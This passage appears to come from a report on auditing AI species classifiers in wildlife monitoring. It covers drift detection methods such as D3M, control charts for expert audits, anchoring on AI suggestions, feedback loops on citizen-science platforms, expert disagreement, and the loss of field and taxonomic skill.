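index = Σ (*q*<sub>*i*</sub> − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>) ln(*q*<sub>*i*</sub> / *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

A common rule is to treat an index value above 0.2 as a warning. That rule would work badly for a rare bird. Suppose 4% of recordings score in the top band, 6% in the middle and 90% at the bottom. If the top and middle shares both halve, the index is only 0.04, even though the programme has lost half of its detections.

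A third approach relies on disagreement between models. Several models can fit the old data equally well and still differ on unfamiliar records, so more disagreement suggests that the classifier's predictions are less reliable. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a method called D3M. It trains a classifier whose final layer is a probability distribution, from which it can draw many slightly different versions of the model. It then resamples many batches of held-out data from the original period and, for each batch, records the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main prediction. It raises an alarm if the highest rate on a new batch exceeds, for example, 90% of the original values.

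Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where accuracy was known to have fallen, though none involved wildlife. With batches of 50 records, D3M raised the alarm 99% of the time for tissue slides from new hospitals, 74% for a new set of everyday photographs and 69% for heart-disease records. A method based on input distance raised the alarm 69%, 5% and 27% of the time. With batches of ten, D3M's rates fell to 89%, 40% and 38%. D3M raised few alarms on hospital records where the classifier's accuracy stayed about the same over time.

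### What D3M guarantees

The mathematical guarantees for D3M cover an idealised version that can search through every model with low error on the old data. They apply to two-class classifiers and assume that only P(*X*) changes, so the correct label for each record stays the same.

If no other plausible model disagrees with the classifier more on the new data than on the old, the false-alarm rate stays close to the level the user chose, provided the training set was large. If one does disagree more, the method detects the change with high probability given enough new records, as long as the highest disagreement among these models also rises. If the highest disagreement does not rise, detection is hardly more likely than a false alarm, however many records arrive. This can happen with a poorly trained classifier, because other plausible models already disagree with it a great deal on the old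 data.

The number of new records needed grows with 1 / (*ξ* − 2*ε*)<sup>2</sup>, where *ξ* is the largest rise in disagreement and *ε* is the classifier's original error rate. If disagreement rises by 30 percentage points, a classifier with a 10% error rate needs about four times as many records as one with a 5% error rate, other things being equal.

These guarantees concern disagreement, not error. Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that a rise in disagreement implies a rise in error, but it requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. That distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. Disagreement between two fixed models is an event, so its probability can't rise by more than the distance, and the condition is never met when the inputs have changed. The case for trusting D3M to ignore harmless changes therefore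 rests on its experiments.

### A change that label-free methods can't detect

The assumption that labels keep their meaning matters for every label-free method. The error rate of a classifier *f* is

error = average over records *x* of P(*Y* ≠ *f*(*x*) | *X* = *x*)

A classifier's error rate is an average over the records it sees. P(*X*) determines how often each record appears, and P(*Y* | *X*) determines how often the classifier is wrong on it. A label-free detector decides whether to raise an alarm from the records alone, whatever distances, scores or disagreements it calculates. If P(*Y* | *X*) changes but P(*X*) does not, the distribution of those calculations stays the same, so the chance of an alarm is no higher than the false-alarm rate, even if the classifier is now wrong half the time.

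Solozobov checked this on 1.37 million loans by changing some outcomes while leaving every applicant's data the same. Four label-free measures did not change at all in any period. This result was guaranteed, so it confirms the argument but adds no independent evidence for it.

Bats are a possible wildlife example. Suppose two species have identical calls, and the software labels all of them as the more common species. At first, 90% of the labels are right. Then the more common species declines, the other increases, and only half of the labels are right. The recordings and the scores look the same as before. An expert listening to the recordings could not detect the change either, so someone would have to catch some bats to identify their species.

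Most lookalikes are less similar than this. An expert can usually tell a Grant's gazelle from a Thomson's gazelle in a clear photograph. If one replaced the other, P(*X*) would change slightly. A detector that reduces each image to a few numbers could miss the change, but an expert audit would catch it.

Unlike animals in a monitoring programme, people in some fields deliberately exploit this weakness in drift detectors. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes fraudsters who change their methods but keep their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones.

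### A control chart for repeated audits

Repeated expert audits can detect any change in a classifier's errors that an expert can recognise in the records. But each audit covers only a sample, so the error rate it measures varies by chance. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, shows how much chance variation to expect.

Suppose experts label 400 random records each quarter, and the classifier has been wrong on 5% of them. The usual alarm limit is three standard errors above the baseline:

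0.05 + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.083

The limit is about 8.3%, so the alarm sounds at 34 or more errors. If nothing has changed, that happens about once in 480 audits, or once in 120 years.

If the true error rate rises to 8%, an audit will find 32 errors on average, which is just below the limit, and will have only about a 40% chance of finding the 34 or more needed to set off the alarm. Over four audits, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 85%, and the average wait for an alarm would be around eight months. If the rate rose to 12%, the first audit would set off the alarm about 99% of the time.

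One audit would need about 1,100 records to have a 90% chance of detecting the rise to 8%. There are cheaper ways to improve the odds:

- **A lower limit.** Three standard errors suits a factory that takes measurements all day, but it is very cautious for four audits a year. With a limit of two standard errors, 29 errors would be enough for an alarm. A single audit would then catch the rise nearly three-quarters of the time, with a false alarm about once in eight years.
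- **Pooling.** A full year of audits at the higher rate gives 1,600 records. Judged together against their own three-standard-error limit, they would reveal the rise about 98% of the time.

If the 5% baseline came from a single audit that found 20 errors in 400 records, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.1% to 7.6%. Averaging several audits before setting the limit is safer, as is comparing each spring with earlier springs if accuracy varies by season.

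A chart of overall error can also miss the most important failure. If badgers appear in 2% of records and the classifier's recall for them falls from 80% to 40%, the overall error rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points. A single audit would trigger an alarm about 2% of the time. If detecting badgers is important, the programme needs a separate chart of badger recall, with more of the labels allocated to records likely to contain missed badgers.

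### Finding the cause

A control chart can signal an alarm without showing what changed, and it can stay steady even if the animals are being recorded less well than before. Two other checks can help.

At a fixed reference site, the programme has evidence that doesn't depend on the recorder. A surveyor might count birds there every year while the recorder runs, or staff might play the same sounds at the same volume from the same distances. If the programme detects fewer of the played sounds than it did last year, a change in the birds can't be the reason. However, one site can't represent the rest, and staff may take better care of its microphone than of the others.

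A programme can separate changes in its software from changes in the world by keeping a frozen copy of its original classifier, which it never updates. Suppose the original found 1,000 calls in the 2024 recordings, and its replacement finds 1,300 in those from 2026. The programme then runs each version on the other year's recordings. The frozen version finds 800 calls in 2026, and the replacement finds 1,600 in 2024. Both versions show a fall of about 20%, so the apparent 30% increase came from the update. This comparison requires the old recordings as well as the old software.

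The table shows what each check would be expected to find after a fall in detections.

| Cause | Fresh random audit | Sounds played at the reference site | Frozen model on new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer birds | Recall unchanged | As many detected as before | Fewer detections |
| Failing microphones | Recall lower or unchanged | Fewer detected | Fewer detections |
| Stricter new classifier | Recall lower | Fewer detected | As many detections as before |

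Failing microphones may not change the audit's results, because experts can't label a call that was never recorded. In that case, only the reference site can distinguish failing microphones from a real decline, and only if its own microphone is failing in the same way as the others. The random audit is still the only check that covers every site, but it assumes that the experts label as accurately as they did when they set the baseline.

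## What makes a human label independent of the AI

An expert's label can depend on the AI it is supposed to check. The expert may have seen the AI's answer before giving their own, or the AI may have chosen which records the expert received. The expert may also know about the animal only from the photograph or recording that the AI analysed, so anything missing from that record can mislead them both.

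Each kind of dependence has its own remedy. A blind label is one a person gives without seeing the AI's output for that record. Drawing records at random from everything the sensor captured prevents the AI filter from determining which ones people label. An observation made without the sensor, such as a surveyor's count, also avoids relying on the same record as the AI. A team can use one remedy without the others. For example, an expert might label images blind when all of them had passed the filter, or label a random draw with the AI's answer beside each image.

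The table shows which errors each check can reveal in a camera-trap survey of badgers.

| Error | Blind label on a flagged image | Blind label on a randomly drawn image | Observation without the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier labels a fox "badger" | Yes | Yes, if drawn | Only as a mismatch in totals |
| Filter discards a badger image | No | Yes, if drawn | Only as a mismatch in totals |
| Image too dark to identify the animal | Only that it is unclear | Only that it is unclear | Yes, if the surveyor finds the badger |
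| Camera doesn't fire | No | No | Yes, if the surveyor finds the badger |

Fieldwork can catch the widest range of errors, but it gives the least information about their cause. If a surveyor finds six occupied badger setts where the camera data indicate two, the surveyor can't tell whether the camera, the filter or the classifier caused the error.

### The relabelled images in Doñana

The expert labels that Santoro and colleagues used to judge volunteers and AI classifiers were independent in some of these ways but not in others. The 55,059 images were a random selection from the cameras, so no AI filter had chosen them. The volunteers and classifiers judged single images, but when the three mammalogists were unsure, they looked at the whole sequence of photographs, where an animal that is unclear in one frame may be obvious in the next.

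MegaDetector found something in 1,357 images that the experts had labeled empty. The experts looked at these images again and changed 370 of the labels, or 27%. These corrections clearly improved the reference data. They affected only 0.7% of all images, but 370 is nearly three times the number of badger images in the final test set.

However, this check covered only one kind of disagreement. Nobody used it to re-examine the roughly 30,000 images that both the experts and MegaDetector had labelled empty. If both missed a rabbit, the image is still labelled "empty". A classifier that also misses the rabbit is then scored as correct, and one that finds it is scored as having made a false positive.

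The number of such images depends on *r*, the share of the experts' oversights that MegaDetector caught:

remaining oversights = 370 × (1 − *r*) / *r*

About 41 remain if *r* is 90%, and 370 if it is 50%. The re-examined images can't be used to estimate *r*, because MegaDetector had found something in all of them. Its usual recall probably overestimates *r*, since dark, distant and half-hidden animals are hard for both people and software to spot.

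DeepFaune, one of the classifiers under test, was also related to MegaDetector, the detector that helped correct the labels. Its developers trained its detection step on image crops from a later version of MegaDetector. If the two systems miss the same animals, images of those animals are especially likely to stay labeled "empty" in the reference data, which would make DeepFaune's measured recall too high.

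The experts could estimate how serious this is by re-examining a random sample of the agreed empties. If they checked 1,000 of the 30,000 and found animals in five, the best estimate would be that about 150 of the 30,000 contain animals.

Checking only disagreements finds many errors per hour, and it is how the Munich experts found the song thrushes they had missed. *Digital Taxonomist* (2021), a study of plant photographs, suggests pointing expert reviewers to records where the model disagrees with the contributor, but warns that this needs care to avoid confirmation bias.

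### What seeing the AI's answer does

An expert who knows why an image has come back for review also knows that a detector found something in it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. Measuring it requires knowing what the person would have said without seeing that answer.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gets this by asking participants to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI prediction. It measures each person's reliance on the AI as

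reliance = |aided − unaided| / (|aided − AI| + |aided − unaided|)

Suppose the true figure is 20%, the participant's unaided estimate is 20% and the AI's prediction is 40%. If the participant then settles on 30%, reliance is 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the participant kept the unaided estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's prediction. This example would also count as automation bias, because the participant started on the correct side of the study's 25% cut-off and followed the AI to the wrong side.

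The clearest measured comparisons come from text labelling. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019), annotators who received suggestions had agreement scores about 0.1 higher than those who did not, which the paper attributes to bias from the suggestions. After the suggestions stopped, the gap persisted in one of the two subject areas and faded in the other. The effect was modest, and annotators who relabelled old texts were about equally consistent with and without suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) also found that crowdworkers anchored on a language model's suggestions, but the task was deliberately ambiguous, and the paper leaves open whether specialists would resist the suggestions better.

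Other results suggest that anchoring depends on the person and the interface. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI had already annotated. They corrected significantly fewer entries when they had to supply the right answer for each one they marked wrong. People with a favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found no sign that trust grew with use. One group's acceptance rate went from 73% to 72%, and another's from 68% to 69%. These steady rates don't show how many of the accepted labels the annotators would have chosen unaided.

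Wildlife researchers warn about anchoring more often than they measure it. *Applying deep learning to right whale photo identification* cautions that a high confidence score could strengthen the anchoring that already occurs in manual matching, and urges data managers to keep verifying identifications independently. An expert on South African proteas takes the opposite view in the forum thread *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, writing that an existing name prompts a closer check. That is plausible for someone who knows a group's pitfalls well, but the same expert says that people in southern Africa often agree with a specialist's identification because of the specialist's reputation.

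Even slight anchoring can distort an audit. In the earlier bird example, if the expert had seen the classifier's "no bird" label and dismissed one faint call as noise, the estimated total would have fallen by 196 windows. Labelling more windows in the same way would only narrow the interval around the wrong figure. Hiding the AI's answer until the expert has saved a label adds almost no work.

### When suggestions become training data

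Some recording platforms show an AI's suggestions to their users and later train the AI on those users' labels. On iNaturalist, people upload photographs of wild plants and animals, and a computer vision model suggests species. The user can accept a suggestion, and other members then agree or propose another name. According to Scientific American, a record becomes "research grade" once the community has identified it to species, and scientists can then use it. *Revisiting Citizen Science Through the Lens of Hybrid Intelligence* (2021) describes a closed loop in which the platform periodically updates the model with its users' labels.

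Research grade normally requires at least two people and a two-thirds majority. Suppose the model names 10% of photographs wrongly and the first user accepts every suggestion. If a second person, working independently, would endorse one in ten of those wrong names, 1% of photographs end up confirmed under the wrong name. If the second person also follows the model, 10% do. A contributor to the 2017 discussion *AI bad fail* pointed out that when classmates both use the AI and then agree with each other, there is only one independent identification. The platform's records don't show how often this happens. They show when a user selected a suggestion, but iNaturalist's *How can I tell if someone selected a computer vision suggestion?* says that they can't distinguish a user who followed it from one who was saving typing.

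In *Identification challenges of Castilleja (Orobanchaceae) on iNaturalist*, Bürger and Chory (2024) examined 105,218 research-grade records of paintbrushes, a genus of about 200 similar wildflower species. The first identification matched the final one in 53.3% of cases when it used computer vision and 48.5% when it didn't. The median time to reach research grade was 3.5 days for computer-assisted records and almost eight days for the others.

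Both differences could arise because the model is better than an unaided beginner, or because later identifiers tend to accept its suggestions. Bürger and Chory did not recheck the final names, so their figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Later identifiers did not copy the model's suggestions wholesale, however, because the community changed or refined nearly half of the computer-assisted first identifications.

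Specialists have seen wrong AI suggestions persist in particular groups of species, but they haven't measured how often this happens. *iNaturalist as a tool in the study of tropical molluscs* describes users confirming AI-suggested names that typically belong to European or North American species, even for animals photographed in Brazil. In the forum thread *Should we be training an AI model*, one contributor says that most or all South American records of a certain katydid, a kind of bush cricket, are of local relatives, so the species' southern limit is unknown.

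Rarely photographed species are the most exposed to AI mistakes. *Is conservation AI ready?* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 10,000 research-grade images of Colombian vertebrates. For species with fewer photographs than 90% of the others, predicted accuracy was 6–12% in most groups and 41% for mammals. Newer models may do better, but the test treated the research-grade names as correct, so if users had confirmed an AI's mistake, the test would have marked a model correct for repeating it.

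Pl@ntNet, a plant-identification app with a similar loop, tries to protect its labels by giving skilled users more influence. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, give the weight of a user who has correctly identified *n* species as

*w* = *n*<sup>0.5</sup> − *n*<sup>0.2</sup> + 0.74

Once a user has correctly identified eight species, their weight passes 2, which is enough to validate a record alone. Species from a user's own observations count ten times as much as species from votes on other people's, because someone standing beside the plant can see more than the photograph shows. But an identification counts as correct if it matches the label the system currently accepts, and the formula doesn't distinguish a user who worked out the name from one who accepted the app's suggestion. Lefort and colleagues evaluated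 the system on 26,811 observations with votes from 98 botanical experts. Those experts voted on a platform that proposes species, so some may have seen its suggestions before voting.

AI suggestions and human labels also form a loop in birdwatching. The Cornell Lab of Ornithology runs both Merlin, an app that names birds from their sounds, and eBird, which collects birdwatchers' checklists for science. eBird tells users not to report a Merlin suggestion that they haven't considered independently. It also asks them to upload their recordings, which help to train Merlin. The model needs more than 100 recordings to learn a species, according to the Lab's *Merlin Sound ID*. eBird's *Merlin Photo ID in Manage Media* explains that a model trained on eBird photographs also suggests names for new ones.

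The evidence of harm here is mostly anecdotal. In Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes*, a volunteer reviewer in Maryland said that dubious reports had greatly increased his workload. They included a surge in reports of Philadelphia vireos, which sound very much like the more common red-eyed vireo. Audubon says it is not yet clear whether such reports have affected eBird's data quality. Merlin's project manager thinks birders probably overlooked Philadelphia vireos in the past. If so, part of the increase corrects earlier undercounting.

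Analysts can adjust for some of this. In *Modeling intra-observer variation in species detections reveals diverse patterns of change*, Crowley, Auer and colleagues (2026) built an index that tracks how each eBird user's detection rate changes from year to year. They name new tools, learning and ageing as possible causes of these changes. The index improved predictions for most species, but a rise in the number of species someone reports doesn't show whether the extra birds were there. The problem could soon grow, since TechRadar's *An update to the popular Merlin Bird ID app* reported in July 2026 that Merlin would be able to send its identifications to eBird automatically.

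A platform could measure the effect of its suggestions by hiding them for a random share of uploads until the user had entered a name, then having outside experts label both groups blind. iNaturalist has done part of this by having validators check a random sample of records to estimate its accuracy. Some users distrusted the result because the platform had chosen validators by their reputation on iNaturalist rather than by outside credentials.

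### Checking the whole chain in the field

Blind labels on random recordings still can't show whether the recordings represent the birds present. Jarrett and Willis (2024), in *Acoustic detection rate can outperform traditional survey approaches in estimating relative densities*, tested this on an upland estate in Scotland. They placed recorders at 83 random points and ran BirdNET on the recordings. Fieldworkers also walked fixed survey routes (transects) and counted the birds they saw or heard. As a reference for both methods, the team separately mapped the breeding territories of four species of wading bird, visiting every occupied area at least three times.

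The researchers used each method's data to predict territory density across the estate. In the table, *R*<sup>2</sup> is the share of the variation in mapped density that the predictions explained, and recall is BirdNET's score on three-second clips that people had labelled.

| | Territories | BirdNET recall | *R*<sup>2</sup>, recorders | *R*<sup>2</sup>, transects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curlew | 47 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
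| Oystercatcher | 28 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Lapwing | 51 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Golden plover | 27 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

BirdNET missed more than 80% of the clips with curlews, yet it led to a better map than the fieldworkers' counts did, partly because its misses were fairly even. Over five-minute recordings, the amount of curlew calling it found closely tracked the amount people labelled. An audit that reported only recall would have made the recorders look much worse than they were.

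Golden plovers near their nests were mostly quiet once incubation began, while others called frequently on lower ground some distance from any territory. An expert could have labelled every call correctly and still put the plovers in the wrong place, and no audit of the labels could have found the error.

People also made the territory maps, and they can over- or undercount. But third and later visits found only four new territories across all the species, which suggests that the maps were nearly complete. The recorders required about four days of fieldwork, compared with 18 for the transects, though labelling recordings and validating BirdNET took another ten days. These results come from one estate in one breeding season.

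*Counting the chorus* (Navine, Camp and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer comparison, with three years of recordings and distance-sampling data collected side by side in Hawai‘i. In distance sampling, an observer at a fixed point notes how far away each bird is, and a model uses the decline in detections with distance to estimate how many birds the observer missed. The study covered eight native forest birds, four of them endangered, in habitats from dry subalpine woodland to rainforest. For all eight, call density, the measure from the score-band audits, was strongly correlated with estimated bird density.

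This result tests the microphones, the classifier and the expert validation together, and is good evidence that call density can track a population. It doesn't let us convert call density into a number of birds, because two measures can rise and fall together even if one is always far too low. Observers in thick forest also find many birds by ear, so both methods can miss a bird that stays silent.

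Paired surveys can also reveal differences between devices. The American Ornithological Society's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* reports that 92% of people's identifications were correct, compared with 86% of Merlin's. People correctly identified eight species that Merlin never did, and Merlin correctly identified four that people missed. Two devices running Merlin at the same time produced different species lists in 57% of the counts. Someone labelling only one device's recording would not have known that the other had picked up different birds.

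### When the experts disagree

A blind label from an expert can still be wrong. In *Species identification by experts and non-experts* (Austen, Bindemann and colleagues, 2016), people judged whether two pictures of bumblebees showed the same species. Experts and non-experts were both right less than 60% of the time, although the experts were more consistent and more cautious about committing to an answer. In *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images* (Austen, Bindemann and colleagues, 2018), people licensed to survey for great crested newts identified newts from photographs. All of them recognised the native species, but they often disagreed with each other, and the more experienced were no more accurate.

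Poor image quality is part of the difficulty. In *Is AI currently capable of identifying wild oysters?* (2025), annotators' accuracy rose from 47% to 55% as image quality improved. Physical specimens don't guarantee a correct name either. Bürger and Chory cite *Quantifying error in occurrence data*, which found no significant difference in accuracy between iNaturalist records and museum specimens of flowering plants in the south-eastern United States.

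Having two experts label some of the same records blind shows how far to trust either of them. But raw agreement is misleading for rare species. Suppose two experts each hear a bird in ten of 500 windows, and only five of those windows are the same. They agree on 490 windows, or 98%, but would agree on about 96% by chance because nearly every window is empty. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

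*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here *κ* is about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This describes the two people's agreement better, since they agreed on only five of the 15 windows in which at least one of them heard the bird.

Someone then has to settle the disagreements. For *Snapshot Serengeti, high-frequency annotated camera trap images of 40 mammalian species*, five researchers labelled 4,149 random sets of animal images, and 271 of the sets received more than one expert label. Two of the paper's authors made the final decision when an expert disagreed with the volunteers' consensus or had marked a set as especially difficult or impossible. As in Doñana, a mistake shared by the expert and the other labellers would normally have gone unexamined. The volunteers had no "impossible" option, so they were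 automatically counted as wrong on the sets that experts judged impossible, which made up 30 of the 142 disagreements between the two groups.

Adjudicators can also cause anchoring. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) notes that annotators tend to agree with their reviewers and that reviewers may cling to their first judgement. It suggests giving annotators labels for in-between cases, which a team can examine separately.

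Since experts make mistakes, some of an AI's apparent errors are really the experts' errors, as the missed song thrushes and many of the 370 Doñana images show. A team can use the AI to find these errors and still keep its human labels independent if it saves the experts' blind labels first. A second expert then reviews the disagreements, including records where the first expert found an animal and the AI found nothing, along with a random sample of the agreements. The second expert sees both labels but not which one came from the AI. Because the team knows each agreement's chance of being sampled, it can estimate how many shared mistakes remain, though only those the second expert can recognise.

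## Loss of field and taxonomic skill

Drawing records at random and hiding the AI's answers won't help if the auditors can't recognise the AI's mistakes. If a classifier mislabels 8% of records and the experts who audit it miss 40% of those mistakes, they will report an error rate of 4.8% (0.08 × 0.60).

That result would look normal on the earlier control chart, where a programme audited 400 records a quarter and expected about 20 errors, because these auditors would report about 19. The 95% interval would be about 2.7% to 6.9% with 400 records and about 4.1% to 5.5% with 4,000, so neither would include the true figure.

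Auditors can also reject labels that are right. If *e* is the true error rate, *m* the share of mistakes that the auditors miss and *a* the share of correct labels that they reject, then

reported error = *e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*a*

If the same auditors rejected 3.5% of the correct labels, they would report an error rate of 8.0%, which would match the true rate only by chance. Two in five of the labels they listed as mistakes would be correct.

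Comparing repeated audits also depends on the auditors' miss rate, *m*, staying the same. If the classifier's error rate stays at 8% while the auditors go from missing 10% of its mistakes to missing 40%, the reported rate falls from 7.2% to 4.8%. The classifier would appear to make a third fewer mistakes because the auditors had got worse at finding them.

Deskilling means losing the ability to do a task unaided, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the task. AI identification could cause it by leaving experts out of practice or by giving beginners no reason to learn. But ecologists worried about the loss of field skills long before they had AI, so AI may not be the cause of a shortage of good auditors.

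### Fewer ecologists in the field

Masashi Soga and Kevin Gaston made the best-known recent case for a decline in *Extinction of experience among ecologists* (Trends in Ecology & Evolution, 2025). "Extinction of experience" originally described the public's dwindling contact with nature, and they applied it to ecologists. Butler's summary for the news site Mongabay lists the causes the article gives. Long field trips cost money and are hard to combine with a family, urban universities struggle to get students into wild places, and concern about carbon emissions discourages distant travel. Drones, camera traps and environmental DNA (genetic traces that organisms leave in water or soil) also make direct observation seem less necessary. Soga and Gaston warn that researchers without field experience may misread their data, and that students will have fewer people to learn from.

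Their article is more an argument than a measurement, and measurements are scarce. Ríos Saldaña, Delibes Mateos and Ferreira (2018), in *Are fieldwork studies being relegated to second place in conservation science?*, examined conservation papers published from 1980 to 2014 and found that fieldwork-based publications fell by 20% while modelling studies rose by 600% and data-analysis studies by 800%. They blame academic publishing and reward systems, along with society's changing priorities.

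The ecologist Cassie Freund objects in *Why fieldwork is still crucial for science research* that the team sampled only 386 of 59,575 papers, or about 11 for each year. A random sample of that size is still enough to reveal a large change over several decades. Freund's other objection, that many studies combine fieldwork with modelling and it isn't clear how the team classified them, is harder to answer. The number of conservation papers also grew greatly over those decades, so field studies could have become a smaller share of the literature even as ecologists did more of them.

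Nuttall (2026), in *#Yourpalaeolife*, notes that very few empirical studies of the supposed decline exist in any natural science. Her survey of 157 early-career palaeontologists gives a fairly healthy picture. About 85% were interested in fieldwork, and nearly 70% had joined a trip their institution had organised in the previous three years. Training was a bigger problem, and 44% named lack of funding as an obstacle. The survey probably attracted people who care about fieldwork, and Nuttall can't say whether participation is rising or falling because there is no earlier survey for comparison. AI was not on the list of obstacles, although respondents could add their own.

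In January 2026, *Nature* published a feature called "The Future of Fieldwork in the Age of AI". *"Extinction of Experience"?* (Shea, 2026) describes the feature's opening example, a plant ecologist who wrote a dissertation on flowering times but "didn't touch a single petal". He built an algorithm to analyse the digitised captions of a million herbarium specimens. Nobody could have examined a million plants in the field, so the project may not have replaced any fieldwork, but he finished his training without the practice that fieldwork gives.

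Another researcher in the feature had processed data on zebras for years without seeing the animals, and had at first been entirely opposed to fieldwork. When she finally visited the Serengeti, she was amazed that the field scientists could get hard data from something as complex as zebra social life. Stories like these show that an ecologist can now build a career on data that other people or machines collected, though not how common such careers are.

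### A shortage of taxonomists

Auditing also needs taxonomists, the specialists who describe and identify species. For a European assessment, CETAF, a network of European natural history collections, worked with two partners to apply the categories that conservationists use for endangered animals to the people who study insects. CETAF's *Who will save us?* summarises the results. The team searched a decade of scientific papers, surveyed more than 1,500 taxonomists, and concluded that 12 of 29 insect orders (41.4%) lacked enough specialists. Even the four largest orders, which include beetles, flies, butterflies and bees, had adequate coverage in only a fraction of countries.

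The 41.4% measures a shortage at one time, so it can't show how fast the number of taxonomists is falling, although CETAF also reports that the profession is ageing. It also doesn't measure how accurately the remaining taxonomists identify insects. Because of the shortage, an audit programme in some countries may find nobody who can check a classifier's labels for a whole order of insects. Ireland, Latvia and Malta were among the countries with too few specialists.

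AI identification tools can hardly have caused this shortage. The assessment, published in 2022, drew on papers from the previous decade, and taxonomists close to retirement that year began work long before such tools existed. CETAF's director points to training, which is limited partly because many taxonomists work in museums and rarely meet university students. Denim and Tweed's *Natural history is dying; long live the natural historians* is by a botanist who is now the senior one in a department where he was once at best the third-most skilled plant taxonomist. It traces the same worry among biologists back to at least 1950.

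Other explanations for the decline in fieldwork don't involve AI either. In *Removing institutional barriers to long-term fieldwork is critical for advancing ecology*, Rafiq, Jordan and colleagues blame limited funding and pressure to publish quickly. Camera traps and drones reduced the need for site visits before AI could classify their images, although classifiers have since made it practical to collect far more images.

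AI could still make the shortage worse. The Irish Times reports that Baker Consultants and Warwick University are developing microphones that non-specialists can use to record soil invertebrates, and have gathered 2,000 recordings from British farms. Few people have ever been able to identify soil animals by ear, so the project takes little work from existing experts, and it extends monitoring to places that nobody would otherwise survey. But if employers can collect data this way, they have less reason to pay to train experts. To measure how much AI contributes to the shortage, researchers would have to track people's unaided skill in organisations that adopt AI at different times, and the experiments so far are much smaller than that.

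### Learning with identification apps

Some bird identification apps are digital field guides, in which the user compares the bird with pictures and descriptions. Others identify the species automatically from a photograph or recording. Only automatic identification takes over the task a learner would otherwise practise, so we can learn little about AI from the experiments with digital guides.

*Effectiveness of mobile apps in teaching field-based identification skills* (Thomas and Fellowes, 2017) compared an app with a pocket bird book among 91 students at the University of Reading. During three one-hour field sessions, 51 students used the book and 40 used the app. Before and after the sessions, the students tried to name 30 common birds from photographs without help. The average score rose from 9.7 to 15.6, with no significant difference between the book and app groups.

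The students then used their book or app to identify six unfamiliar birds from videos. Again the groups did not differ significantly. When the researchers excluded nine students who already knew birds well, the book users averaged 3.11 correct answers and the app users 2.49, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.047). The students had the guide in front of them, so this result concerns how easy it was to search. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because students without smartphones had to use the book.

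*Comparing digital identification guides with traditional guidebooks in a bird field trip* (Vanhöfen, Randler and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for 133 students. The book and app groups did not differ in their knowledge of bird species before or after the trip. The book users felt more competent afterwards and reported more interest in birds, which might matter if it keeps them learning.

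*Does Using Artificial Intelligence in Citizen Science Support Volunteers’ Learning?* (Pankiv and Kloetzer, 2024) provides the most direct comparison with automatic identification. The researchers randomly assigned computer science students with no background in ornithology to three groups. One group recorded birds in eBird and had to identify the species themselves. The second used Merlin, which identified birds automatically from photographs or sounds, and the third was a control group. The eBird users scored higher than the Merlin users on a later test of bird knowledge.

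This fits the idea that people learn less when software does the identifying, but the two apps differ in other ways. eBird users are asked to keep lists, and writing down each species could help them remember it. The participants were also complete beginners who used the apps briefly. An auditor needs to tell apart species that even experienced birdwatchers confuse, and an experiment on familiar neighbourhood birds can't show whether Merlin helps or hinders people trying to reach that level.

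In another experiment, automatic identification appeared to help people learn. *AI-Assisted Binoculars Improve Learning in Novice Birders* (2025) tested binoculars that connect to Merlin and display the bird's name in the field of view. Twenty people, most of them novices, looked at 20 stuffed or model birds. They had the AI's help with ten species and no help at all with the other ten. They learned names only from the set the AI had helped them with.

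However, in the unaided half of the experiment, participants had no way to find out what the birds were. With the AI on, they also tried each identification three times and wrote down the answers. The result shows that people learn more from seeing and writing a bird's name than from looking at an unnamed bird. A fairer test would give the control group a field guide. The paper warns that people who depend on automatic identification may have fewer chances to develop their own skill.

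Plants are harder for beginners to identify than common birds, partly because many grasses and seedlings look alike. In *Citizen Science Apps in a Higher Education Botany Course* (Pernat, Gathof and colleagues, 2023), 39 students surveyed 20 grassland plots in Berlin, each four metres square. They used Pl@ntNet, which suggests names automatically, in April and printed identification keys in June. A botanist had surveyed the same plots the year before.

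The students missed between 77.5% and 81.2% of the species the botanist found, whichever tool they used. They found an average of 12 to 14 species per plot, while the botanist found 37. The gap was just as large in April, so dry weather can't explain it, though some plants may have dried out by June. The researchers found no sign that using the app had taught the students anything.

The experiment can't show whether the app was better or worse than the printed keys, because the season changed along with the tool. The less experienced group also took a two-week identification course between the surveys. Afterwards, they reported significantly fewer plants that don't grow in Berlin or in that type of grassland. The researchers attribute this drop to the course.

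The study also shows that an audit comparing only species totals could miss the students' mistakes. Across all the plots, the two groups of students recorded 182 and 188 species, and the botanist recorded 185. But 59 of the 182 species on the less experienced group's list don't normally grow in dry grassland, and 34 had never been recorded in Berlin.

### Evidence from doctors and programmers

The people in these experiments were still learning. There is little evidence that experienced taxonomists lose skill after using AI, and the closest parallel comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen, much as a detector draws a box around an animal.

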